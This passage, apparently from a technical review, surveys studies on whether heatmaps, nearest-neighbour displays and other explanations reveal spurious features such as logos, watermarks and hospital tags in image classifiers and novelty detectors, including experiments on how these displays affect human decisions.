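| Highest class probability | 55.8% | 66.3% |

The distance-based detector was better at noticing the annotations but almost useless for predicting errors.

Anthony and Kamnitsas also covered each mark with pixels from elsewhere in the same image and compared the diagnoses with and without the mark. Some were correct only when the mark was present. When they kept only predictions with a high class probability, such cases made up a larger share of the remaining marked images. They did not measure how much removing a mark changed the novelty score.

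With tissue slides, the hospital can affect distances as much as the disease does. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined the 50 nearest neighbours of tissue images in the feature spaces of ten general-purpose networks. Cancer type influenced the neighbours more than the hospital did in only one of the ten. A later version of this measure, set out in *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), is

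robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

where SO counts neighbours with the same tissue class from another hospital, and OS counts neighbours with a different class from the same hospital. With 30 of the first kind and 20 of the second, the index is 0.6. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a study of 20 networks in which the index ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. Networks can improve on this measure. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), extra training raised the index by 0.048 to 0.366, depending on the network.

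These studies tested neighbours, not detectors, but a distance-based detector that uses such features might well flag familiar tissue from a new hospital. Showing the neighbours could reveal the cause only if the display also named their hospitals.

### The 2020 study of anomaly detectors

In all these tests, researchers started with a feature they already suspected. Explanations would be more valuable if they could reveal features that nobody had thought of. In 2020, Kauffmann and colleagues used heatmaps to look for Clever Hans effects, or right answers for the wrong reasons, in three kinds of anomaly detector:

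- A kernel density estimator compares an image with the training images pixel by pixel, much like D2Neighbors.
- An autoencoder gives a high score to images that it reconstructs poorly.
- A deep one-class model measures how far an image's internal features are from the origin of feature space.

The researchers used images for which they knew the anomalous pixels. Some were handwritten digits altered in known ways, and others came from MVTec, a collection of photographs of 15 kinds of product and material with marked defects. For each detector and category, they calculated

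Clever Hans score = AUROC − similarity between the heatmap and the marked defect

with both terms as percentages. The similarity is the cosine similarity, which is 100% if the map has the same pattern as the marked defect and 0% if they don't overlap. A high Clever Hans score means that the detector finds the defects while its heatmap points elsewhere. These are three of the highest-scoring cases:

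| Detector and product | AUROC | Similarity to marked defect | Clever Hans score | What the example map highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density, wood | 94.7% | 32.1% | 62.6 | Wood stripes instead of small holes |
| Autoencoder, bottle | 95.0% | 25.9% | 69.1 | Fine details near the edge instead of dirt in the centre |
| Deep one-class, zipper | 92.4% | 17.5% | 74.9 | The edge of the fabric instead of the open zipper |

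Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these results mainly to the structure of the detectors, not to spurious correlations in the data. When images have many pixels, each image is about equally far from all the training images. The density estimator then works almost as if it compared each image with the average training image, and the stripes on any piece of wood differ from that average. The autoencoder reconstructed the dirt in the bottle better than some normal details near the edge. The deep model's network had learned to suppress some differences between images, possibly including those caused by defects.

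But a high Clever Hans score doesn't prove that a detector found the defects for the wrong reason. The heatmap breaks down the whole novelty score, while detection depends on the difference between the scores of defective and intact products. Suppose irrelevant details add 8 to every product's score and a defect adds 3. Intact products score 8 and defective ones 11, so the AUROC is 100%, entirely because of the defect. The map still assigns 73% of a defective product's score to irrelevant details. If the irrelevant details and the defect each occupy one pixel, the map's similarity to the marked defect is 35%, and the Clever Hans score is 65. The irrelevant details are still a risk because the scores would shift if they changed.

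Kauffmann and colleagues also tried bagging. They put the three detectors' scores on a common scale and averaged them. On MVTec, the combined detector had a lower Clever Hans score than the deep model, and its maps overlapped with the defects more often. It also had a lower AUROC, which by itself reduces the Clever Hans score. If AUROC falls by 5 points and the map stays equally accurate, the Clever Hans score also falls by 5. The researchers expect the combined detector to work better on new data, but they didn't test it on images taken or processed under different conditions.

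### X-rays, trucks and fish

In a 2024 study, Kauffmann and colleagues also measured what happened when conditions changed. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, reports that the study has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

They first examined PubMedCLIP, a network trained on medical images and their captions. They used its features to train a classifier that recognises COVID-19 in chest X-rays. All the COVID cases came from a varied collection hosted on GitHub, and 62% of the training images from that collection showed COVID. Most of the other X-rays came from an older collection of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), so anything that revealed an image's source helped to predict the label.

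The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It labelled every NIH test image correctly, but it labelled 10 of the 25 GitHub test images without COVID as positive, a false positive rate of 40%. With so few images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 61%.

BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP matched X-rays partly by their printed text. LRP maps of the classifier also highlighted annotations, including marks in the upper right corner that counted as evidence against COVID. The GitHub images without COVID had different marks from the NIH images, which could explain why the classifier often got these GitHub images wrong. But Kauffmann and colleagues did not confirm this by erasing the text. The two collections may also differ in other ways, such as equipment or image quality, that contributed to the errors.

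They did run such a test with photographs of trucks. CLIP, a general-purpose network trained on images and captions, matched two garbage trucks partly by a logo in the lower left corner. The researchers added a similar logo to all 400 test images, which showed eight kinds of truck. Accuracy with CLIP's features fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, and 55% of the errors were trucks wrongly labelled "garbage truck". With three other networks, whose maps did not highlight the logo, accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points, so it is unlikely that the logo simply covered something important.

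To repair the problem, they removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text. With five removed, accuracy was 85.2% on the original images and 85.0% on those with the logo. With 20 removed, it was 81.2% on both, so the logo no longer affected accuracy, but the network had also lost useful information.

The evidence is weaker for fish. The maps showed that CLIP and two other networks, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, matched photographs by the people holding the fish, as Sevillano and colleagues also suspected in the tench case. On images with people, adjusted so that people no longer indicated the class, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% with SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% with BarlowTwins. But SimCLR did no better on images without people (78.4%), so its drop may have had another cause. BarlowTwins reached 81.1% on those images, which is more convincing evidence that it relied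 on people.

### Defects missed after a change of resizing

The frequency maps of D2Neighbors showed that it reacted to fine background detail in photographs of industrial products. Kauffmann and colleagues tested whether this mattered by changing how they shrank the photographs. The original method copied individual pixels, which leaves a lot of fine noise. The new method smoothed the image while shrinking it, which removes much of this noise and generally gives a better picture.

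The better pictures lowered the detector's F1 score from 0.92 to 0.80 and raised the share of missed defects from 4% to 26%. For example, with a threshold of 10, a defective product might score 11, of which 4 comes from the defect and 7 from fine noise. If smoothing reduces the noise's contribution to 3, the product scores 7 and passes inspection.

The repair was a layer that blurs every image before the detector sees it, during both training and use. The researchers also tested the patch-based detector PatchCore. These are the average F1 scores on the five products and materials they studied:

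| Detector | Original resizing | New resizing | Original resizing, with blur | New resizing, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The effect varied a lot between products. For D2Neighbors, F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.67 on wood but only from 0.92 to 0.91 on pills. PatchCore's F1 fell most on toothbrushes, from 0.89 to 0.64.

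Blurring also improved the results with the original resizing, so the fine detail had done little to separate defective products from intact ones and had mostly raised the scores of both. This suggests that resetting the threshold on images shrunk with the new method might also have recovered some of the missed defects, without adding a new layer.

### How to confirm a suspected feature

The truck and defect studies suggest a procedure for developers:

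1. Use maps of many inputs to identify a feature that seems to affect the output but shouldn't.
2. Change only that feature.
3. Measure how the scores and errors change, and compare the result with a control.
4. Make the model less sensitive to the feature.
5. Measure again, on both the original and the changed inputs.

The truck study follows all five steps and uses the other three networks as controls. The resizing test is harder to interpret because smoothing can also blur a real defect. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest this happened with thin bent bristles on the toothbrushes. The X-ray study found a suspicious feature and a high error rate but omitted the second step.

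A heatmap can highlight a feature that the model hasn't learned to use. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs in three settings. In the first, 80% of dog pictures and 20% of cat pictures had a watermark. In the second, half of each had one, and in the third, none did. Only the first classifier could use the watermark to predict the label, and its AUROC fell from 92.3% to 79.0% when the watermark became equally common on both animals. The second classifier's AUROC was about 89% in both tests.

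The heatmaps hardly reflected whether the watermark had predicted the class in training. Five methods, including two versions of LRP, highlighted the watermark for all three classifiers. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in that area's importance, while its role in training explained at most 3%. The researchers ignored whether the importance counted for or against a class, which may have hidden some differences. Even so, a developer who saw a bright watermark on such a map could not tell from it which classifier had the problem, but could find out by changing the watermark.

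These maps were for classifiers. If a novelty detector was trained without watermarked images, a map that highlights a watermark could correctly explain a high novelty score.

Training examples can help with the first step. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) studied a classifier that judged whether film reviews were positive. Some reviews contained a numerical rating, such as "8/10", which revealed the answer. When the researchers replaced each rating with one at the opposite extreme, the classifier changed its label for 38% of the reviews.

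They then checked how often each kind of explanation listed a rating among its top five words. The better of two ordinary feature-importance methods did so for 78% of reviews, while a method that picks out words distinguishing similar training reviews from dissimilar ones did so for 99%. The researchers also found previously unreported artifacts, including a hate-speech classifier's reliance on punctuation. The last step of their procedure is to alter the texts to verify each suspicion. They say the hardest step is the first, in which developers assemble test examples likely to reveal a problem.

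### What the researchers knew

An ordinary user would have lacked much of the information behind these findings. Kauffmann and colleagues stress that BiLRP revealed the text on the X-rays without any information about where the images came from. But they found the 40% false positive rate by separating the test results by source, which requires the source and correct diagnosis of every image. In the defect studies, they knew where the defects were, could run the detector on whole test sets and could change how the computer processed the images. A factory inspector who saw a few bright background pixels on one heatmap would have had little reason to expect that changing the resizing method would make the detector miss a quarter of defects.

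The researchers also had some idea of what to look for, because earlier studies had reported that COVID classifiers learned shortcuts from mixed X-ray collections and that ordinary classifiers used logos to recognise garbage trucks.

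## Can people find a spurious feature they were not told about?

A developer who receives a finished model often does not know what to look for, unlike the researchers who found logos and printed text. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagine an engineer who has to check a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. Nobody has told her that the network relies on a hospital tag in the images.

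### Planting a feature

Adebayo and colleagues planted spurious features, so they knew what a good explanation should reveal. They trained networks on hand X-rays from five age groups, knee X-rays with five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to images of one class in each set, so that a network could recognise that class by the added feature alone.

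Adebayo and colleagues calculated a *spurious score* to check whether a network had learned to rely on a planted feature. They took images that lacked the feature and that the network assigned to other classes, added the feature, and measured what share the network then assigned to the class it had been planted in. For example, if a network assigns 200 untagged hand X-rays to other age groups, and 180 switch to "pre-puberty" when a tag is added, its spurious score is 90%. They called a network spurious if it scored above 85% for a planted feature, and normal if it scored below 10% for all three features and every class.

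The score measures what the network does, so it doesn't depend on any explanation. But only someone who already suspects the tag can calculate it.

### What the heatmaps showed

Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. As a guide, they treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They defined three measures:

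- *Known-signal detection* compares a spurious network's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that marks only the tag. A high value is good.
- *Cause for concern* compares the maps of a spurious and a normal network on untagged images. This represents a developer who doesn't know about the tag and looks at ordinary images. A high value is bad, because the spurious network's maps look normal.
- *False alarm* compares the maps of the two networks on tagged images. A high value is bad, because a normal network's maps look like those of a spurious one. A variant compares the normal network's map with the ideal map that marks only the tag.

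These results with the tag are for two of the four heatmap methods. SmoothGrad averages sensitivity maps over many noisy copies of an image, and Guided Backpropagation keeps only positive signals as it works backwards through the network.

| Measure | Hands, SmoothGrad | Hands, Guided Backpropagation | Dogs, SmoothGrad | Dogs, Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
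| Cause for concern | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Normal network compared with tag-only map | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it. But on the dog photographs, SmoothGrad's maps matched the tag-only map almost as well for networks that did not rely on the tag (0.73) as for networks that did (0.76).

The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown tag, but by their own guide a value of 0.39 means that the two networks' maps were only weakly similar, even on untagged images. This difference might not help the engineer, who has no normal network for comparison and might not connect an odd-looking map with a tag. It may also have nothing to do with the tag, since two normal networks with different random starting weights could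 produce different maps too, and none of the three measures compares two normal networks.

For the blurred background, known-signal detection was only between 0.13 and 0.35 across all methods and image sets, so these maps would have been little help even to someone who suspected the blur.

### Concepts and influential examples

Adebayo and colleagues also tested concept activation, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user chooses. The user supplies images containing the concept, and a simple classifier learns which direction in feature space separates them from other images. The method then measures how the class score changes along that direction.

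When the researchers chose the tag or the stripes as a concept, the method showed that the spurious networks relied on it. It had trouble detecting reliance on the blur, but it produced fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. For the hand X-rays, the researchers also tested the bones and joints that a radiologist would examine. The scores for these concepts did not differ detectably between spurious and normal networks, so a developer who tested only anatomical concepts would have found nothing wrong.

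They also used influence functions to rank training images. For a tagged test image, more of the top-ranked training images had tags if the network relied on the spurious tag. A developer would have to choose a tagged test image and notice the tags to see this. The ranking could even be reassuring, because more of the top-ranked images also came from the test image's own class. If a pre-puberty hand is shown with five other pre-puberty hands, they look like good evidence, although the network may have matched them by their tags.

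### The blinded study

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to assess dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, but only 51 described themselves as researchers or practitioners in the field, and 52 had no familiarity with it. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings:

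| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None (predictions only) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who both knew about possible spurious signals and saw concept activation rejected the spurious model, with a median of 2. This may be because concept activation can give the suspected feature its own score, so users don't have to spot it in a picture.

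The explanations had some effect on people who weren't told about the spurious feature. With heatmaps or concept activation, their median rating was 4 for the normal model and 3 for the spurious one, while the median without explanations was 4 for both. A rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, so these participants had doubts about the spurious model but did not reject it. Influential examples lowered the ratings of both models, which suggests that they made people more doubtful in general rather than helping them detect the spurious feature.

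A one-point gap is also weak evidence by itself. Among participants who were told about possible signals but saw no explanation, the spurious model got a 4 and the normal one a 3. This difference is in the wrong direction, and an explanation can't have caused it.

### Would the result hold for novelty detectors?

All the models in these experiments were classifiers, and no participant had to judge an OOD warning. The training examples were chosen by influence rather than by distance in feature space, and the two methods can select almost entirely different images.

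Nearest neighbours might make some spurious features easier to notice. If a detector flags an untagged X-ray and all the neighbours shown have a tag, the user can see that they all differ from the X-ray in the same way. But if the detector accepts a tagged X-ray because its neighbours also have tags, there is no such difference to see, as with the influential examples. Adebayo and colleagues did not test either case.

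The planted features were also artificial. Each appeared in one class and had no connection with the task, so anyone who noticed it could easily recognise it as spurious. A natural feature, such as the stones in the fox example, can be harder to judge.

### Can a computer tell the explanations apart?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to this study in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They asked whether explanations contain *any* information about an unknown spurious feature, whether or not people can see it. In their test, a second classifier takes the place of the user:

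1. For each planted feature, train 100 spurious and 100 normal networks with different random starting weights.
2. Produce explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and train the second classifier to tell which kind of network an explanation came from.
3. Test it on explanations of new images from the other 30 networks of each kind.

The classifier's accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and 50% is guessing. The idea comes from information theory. For an ideal classifier, the average loss in bits would be

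loss = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. D is 0 if the sets are indistinguishable and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Real classifiers are rarely good enough for this formula to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues used accuracy instead.

They planted a small square, a stripe or noise in two sets of computer-generated shapes, one flat and one three-dimensional. The last column gives the accuracy for heatmaps of images that did not contain the planted feature and did not belong to the class associated with it:

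| Shapes and planted feature | Heatmaps | Influential examples | Concepts | Heatmaps, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% | 59.0% |
| Flat, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% | 68.9% |
| Flat, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% | 61.0% |
| 3D, square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% | 100% |
| 3D, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% | 99.7% |
| 3D, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% | 98.4% |

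All the scores are above 50%, so every kind of explanation contained some information about whether the network was spurious. The comparison uses many networks of each kind, so random differences between individual networks cannot easily explain this result. The comparison therefore covers what the cause-for-concern measure misses.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the earlier measures. They constructed ideal heatmaps, which mark the planted stripe, and useless ones made of random noise. Known-signal detection hardly distinguished them, at 1.00 for the ideal maps and 0.97 for the noise. Their own score was 82% for the ideal maps and 51% for the noise. But Adebayo and colleagues found almost no similarity between random images when they used the same similarity index. The two teams probably scaled their images differently, so this criticism may not fully apply to the original results.

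### Why information is not the same as noticing

The last column of the table shows that an explanation can contain information that a person cannot use. If an image has no square and belongs to another class, even an ideal map has no square to highlight. The classifier still identified the spurious networks for 3D shapes almost perfectly from such maps. Cardozo and colleagues say that these maps show no obvious sign that a person could use.

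Suppose one corner pixel has an average importance of 0.300 in maps from normal networks and 0.304 in maps from spurious ones, and the value varies by only about 0.001 within each group. A classifier trained on thousands of labelled maps can separate the two groups easily, but the two shades would look the same on a screen. A user with a single map also cannot know that 0.304 is unusual.

The classifier had another advantage over users, because its training data included maps from networks with the same planted feature that it later had to detect. The feature was "unknown" only in that nobody described it to the classifier. To build such a tool for a real model, a developer would have to guess the spurious feature and train many networks that rely on it. Even then, the tool would only answer "spurious" or "normal", without naming the feature. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that researchers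 should look for ways to extract this hidden information.

### False alarms

The watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues showed that heatmaps can also make people suspect a feature the model never learned to use. The heatmaps typically gave pixels under a watermark about twice the importance of the average pixel, and this importance was highest in networks trained without watermarks.

Clark and colleagues attribute this mainly to how visually prominent the watermark is. They also reversed the stored brightness values, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The pictures looked the same, and networks trained on them were about as accurate as before. But one version of LRP and another common method now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark, while a second version of LRP still gave it more.

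This problem would not affect D2Neighbors, which compares pixels directly. If a pixel changes from 0.9 to 0.1 in the input and from 0.6 to 0.4 in the training image, the squared difference is 0.09 both before and after, so the novelty map stays the same. A map that traces a score back through a network could change.

The same ambiguity is milder in sound recordings. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to use planted coughs to recognise emotions in speech. Explanations of the network's decisions located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92, and the paper argues that they would reveal the problem to someone who didn't know about it. This is plausible because a cough is easy to hear and name, but the paper did not test it with listeners, and a normal network's explanation also gave the cough some importance.

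In experiments with 1,150 online participants, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that people were worse at predicting a classifier's decisions when given uninformative explanations than when given none. One scenario concerned bias in a classifier of huskies and wolves.

### Searching many heatmaps at once

A spurious feature may appear in only a few images, so a developer who looks at heatmaps one at a time could easily miss it. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) clusters the heatmaps of a whole dataset. An unusual cluster may reveal that the network uses a different strategy for some images. A person still has to decide whether that strategy is valid, as *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) notes.

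Delzer and Bender (2026) tested SpRAy independently in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They used nine versions of five image sets, with spurious features such as watermarks, hospital-specific colours and the sex of the person shown. In most versions, the spurious feature pointed to the wrong class in the smallest groups, which had only 8 of the 800 training images. For four of the nine versions, SpRAy did not separate the images well enough to be useful. Some of the successes required a lot of tuning, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't know the spurious feature could have repeated them.

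Another approach averages heatmaps over named parts of the image. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) trained networks to tell horses from zebras and put watermarks in random corners of some zebra pictures. They used a second model to outline parts such as eyes, mane and hooves, then ranked the parts by average importance. The watermark stood out in the ranking once about 15% of the zebra pictures had one, while accuracy hardly changed until the share passed 25%. Its rank rose as watermarks became more common in training, so the ranking reflected what the network had learned, not only how visible the watermark was.

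But Hinns and Martens had put "watermark" on the list of parts themselves. The method can find an unexpected *use* of a listed part, but it can miss a feature that nobody lists. Automatic outlining doesn't fully solve this. When Adebayo and colleagues tried it, the software separated the hospital tag from the rest of the image in only 25% of examples, and it did not work for stripes or blur.

### Asking people an easier question

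Delzer and Bender had better results with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, a method Bender had helped develop. It doesn't require anyone to name the spurious feature. A generator alters an image slightly so that the classifier switches its label, and a teacher then labels the altered image. Suppose darkening a watermark changes the classifier's label from "not smiling" to "smiling". A teacher who looks at the face will still label it "not smiling", and the disagreement exposes the fault. Developers can then add the altered image to the training data with the correct label.

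This method gave the best average accuracy across groups in six of the nine tests. It raised this accuracy from 51.3% to 79.6% on one version of the smiling dataset, but brought no improvement on one version of the tissue slides. The teacher in these tests was another network, trained on balanced data. A human expert could replace it, but would have to label many altered images, and the method would fail if the expert couldn't recognise the true class.

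### Automated search without a list

Two recent methods try to find spurious features without a list of suspects. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, break a vision transformer's calculations down into thousands of concepts and estimate how strongly each one affects later ones. For concepts s and t, the strength of the connection is

ŵ = (share of cases in which s and t are both active) × w

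where w comes from the learned weights and is the same for every image. To find possible shortcuts, they compare the strength of connections with how often the two concepts occur together.

They checked that the connections matter by switching off the ten most important concepts for each of 50 ImageNet classes. This lowered the accuracy of CLIP, the general-purpose network that had matched trucks by their logos, from 60% to 22%, while switching off random concepts did not lower it. The test shows that CLIP uses these concepts, but not whether any of them is spurious. People still have to look at example images to work out what a concept represents and decide whether the connection is legitimate.

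Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, automated more of the procedure. Their agent, SAIA, uses a language model to guess which attributes affect a classifier's score, then generates or edits images to test each guess. After reaching a conclusion, it creates new images with and without the attribute, and starts again if the scores don't differ as predicted. Most runs took two to four rounds.

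SAIA was tested on 130 models with built-in dependencies, such as a bird detector that responds more strongly to birds on a beach. Its descriptions predicted the models' behaviour better than those of three simpler systems. SAIA did less well with unusual dependencies, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly to aprons worn by men, probably because its language model is biased toward common associations.

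In ten additional models, the score depended on two attributes. SAIA found both attributes in four of the five models that required both, but in only one of the five where either was enough, probably because it stopped after finding one. A developer who removes the first spurious feature should therefore run the search again.

SAIA also found dependencies in widely used models that, according to the researchers, nobody had reported before. CLIP recognised teachers partly by classroom backgrounds, and a detector for self-driving cars relied on crosswalks to find pedestrians. SAIA found these dependencies by experimenting with images, so it did not have to spot them in a heatmap.

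SAIA needs only a score for each image, so a developer could also use it to study a novelty score. But generated images, like masked ones, may score as novel for reasons other than the attribute being tested, so the developer would have to compare generated images with and without that attribute.

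## Do these explanations help people make better decisions?

Users of an OOD detector have to tell correct flags from false alarms, and only experiments with people can show whether neighbours and heatmaps help them do so. Most experiments on explanations use ordinary classifiers. A participant sees an input, the classifier's label and an explanation, then accepts or rejects the label. This tests whether people can spot the classifier's errors, but it doesn't involve an OOD detector or its warnings.

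### Everyday objects and dog breeds

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, compared both kinds of explanation on ImageNet photographs and on 120 breeds of dog. Their 320 lay participants each judged 30 labels. Everyone saw the classifier's confidence. Some participants also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class. About a third of the labels were right, a third were ordinary errors, and a third were errors on adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to fool the classifier. These are the average shares of correct decisions:

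| Explanation | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people did best when shown the nearest training examples. They did about as well with Grad-CAM as with a heatmap of the most prominent object, which came from a separate network and contained no information about the classifier. Any benefit from the heatmaps may therefore have come from drawing attention to the object rather than from showing how the classifier worked.

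Seeing the nearest training examples could help people reject a wrong label or accept a right one. When the classifier labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", the nearest training images of lorikeets showed a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. When it correctly recognised partly hidden African hunting dogs, the nearest images showed the same species close up.

The low score for neighbours on dogs comes from the adversarial images. On ordinary dog photographs, weighted by how often easy and hard cases occur, people shown neighbours scored 82.9%. A simple rule that accepts every label above a confidence threshold scored 81.1%, and people shown heatmaps or only the model's confidence did worse than the rule. On adversarial dog images, people did best with confidence alone, because both neighbours and heatmaps tended to lead them to accept wrong labels. The neighbours often showed a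 breed that looked almost identical to the true one, and lay participants could not tell the two apart.

The figures in the table are useful for comparing displays, but they don't predict accuracy in practice. Someone who rejected every dog label would have been correct about 67% of the time, more often than any of the groups, but the participants did not know that most of the labels were wrong.

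Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether people make better decisions when a heatmap overlaps well with the labelled object. The strongest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and those for the other combinations of heatmap and dataset were close to zero. Measuring this overlap therefore can't replace testing a heatmap with people.

### Faithful neighbours can still mislead

The classifier in the 2021 study did not use the neighbours to make its decision. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) tested classifiers that do decide by comparing images. One of them, a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, chooses the most common class among the 20 nearest training images and displays up to five of them. Another, CHM-Corr, re-ranks the 50 nearest images by how well small patches match the input and marks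 the matching patches in its display.

The study had 709 participants, about 60 for each display and dataset, and half of the labels they judged were wrong. These are the shares of correct decisions for four of the six displays:

| Display | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation (ordinary classifier) | 81.6% | 65.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 75.8% | 64.8% |
| CHM-Corr, matching patches marked | 77.2% | 69.7% |
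| CHM-Corr, same images without marks | 77.6% | 65.7% |

People who saw plain neighbours rejected 33% of the wrong bird labels, compared with 41% for people without an explanation. The display was faithful in that the neighbours had contributed to the classifier's decision, but people still relied on it too much. This is understandable because a classifier that confuses two similar species will often find neighbours that look like the input.

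The groups judged answers from different classifiers on different images, so errors may have been easier to spot in some groups. This could partly explain why people without an explanation did best on ImageNet. The last two rows of the table are easier to compare because both displays used the same classifier and differed only in the marks. The marks raised accuracy by 4 points on birds and made almost no difference on ImageNet. They may help most when people don't know which details distinguish the classes. BiLRP also connects matching parts of two images and might help in a similar way, but this study did not test it.

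The marks also made people more sceptical of correct answers. With CHM-Corr, people rejected 53% of the wrong bird labels but accepted 86% of the right ones, compared with 90% for people without an explanation.

The researchers also calculated what accuracy would be if the classifier decided the cases in which it was confident and people decided the rest. This resembles using an OOD detector to send unusual inputs to a person. Average accuracy across four classifiers rose from 85.8% to 87.9% on ImageNet but stayed at 86.8% on birds. The ImageNet gain was 2.5 points both with CHM-Corr's display and with no explanation, so the benefit seems to have come from dividing the work rather than from the explanations.

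### Showing neighbours from several classes

STOOD-X shows neighbours only from the predicted class, while Stoica and colleagues add neighbours from other classes. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, tested a similar choice with 60 lay participants and a bird classifier. One group saw five neighbours from the predicted species. The other saw one neighbour from each of the five species that the classifier considered most likely. Overall accuracy was 54.6% in the first group and 64.6% in the second, but the groups made different kinds of mistakes:

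| Neighbours shown | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Five from the predicted species | 91.0% | 22.3% |
| One from each of five likely species | 79.8% | 49.3% |

The first group had little chance to notice that another species looked just as similar. The second group could see this, so they doubted the classifier more often, including when it was right.

Which display is better depends on how often the classifier is wrong. It mislabelled half of the images selected for the experiment, but only 11.4% of the full test set. If people accepted correct labels and rejected wrong ones at the same rates on the full test set as in the experiment, they would make about 832 correct decisions per 1,000 images when shown neighbours from one species, and 763 when shown neighbours from several. Accepting every label would give 886. Showing several species would lead to more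 correct decisions than showing one species only if more than about 29% of labels were wrong.

Flagged inputs could well be such a group, because a good detector selects inputs the classifier is likely to get wrong. A hospital might also prefer the mixed display at a lower error rate if missing a wrong diagnosis is much worse than checking a right one. However, every bird in the experiment belonged to a species the classifier knew, and the right species was probably often among the five. With an unknown species, users would have to notice that the bird matches none of the neighbours.

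### Predicting the classifier and misreading the image

People can get better at predicting a classifier's answers without getting better at judging whether those answers are right. In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) asked 149 online participants to predict whether a classifier would label each image as related to baseball. Participants also gave their own answer for each image, then learned the classifier's. In the last two of three rounds, one group also saw each image's four nearest neighbours.

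Each round had 20 images, and the classifier got 14 right. In the final round, participants who were shown neighbours predicted an average of 14.3 answers correctly, compared with 12.8 for those who were not. Someone who always expected the classifier to be right would have scored 14, only slightly below the average with neighbours. The neighbours helped most when they belonged to the class the classifier chose, and tended to mislead people when they did not.

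The neighbours also affected how people themselves labelled the images. The group that saw them labelled 98.9% of images correctly in the first round, before the neighbours appeared, but only 92.4% and 93.4% in the next two. The other group stayed at about 98%. For one image, 99% of people who didn't see neighbours answered correctly, compared with 56% of those who did. The researchers had often chosen images whose neighbours came from the other class, so the effect may be smaller with typical images.

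This is another reason for clinicians to judge a scan before they see the display.

### Why did examples help in one study and mislead people in another?

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that examples helped people override a wrong prediction. Their 26 participants thought aloud while judging either whether a person earned more than $50,000 or which of five professions a short biography described. They first decided without AI. They then saw the same cases again with the AI's prediction and one of two explanations: the importance of each feature, or the two nearest training examples. The AI was right in 62.5% of the cases. These are the shares of correct decisions:

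| Task | Without AI | Feature importance | Nearest examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

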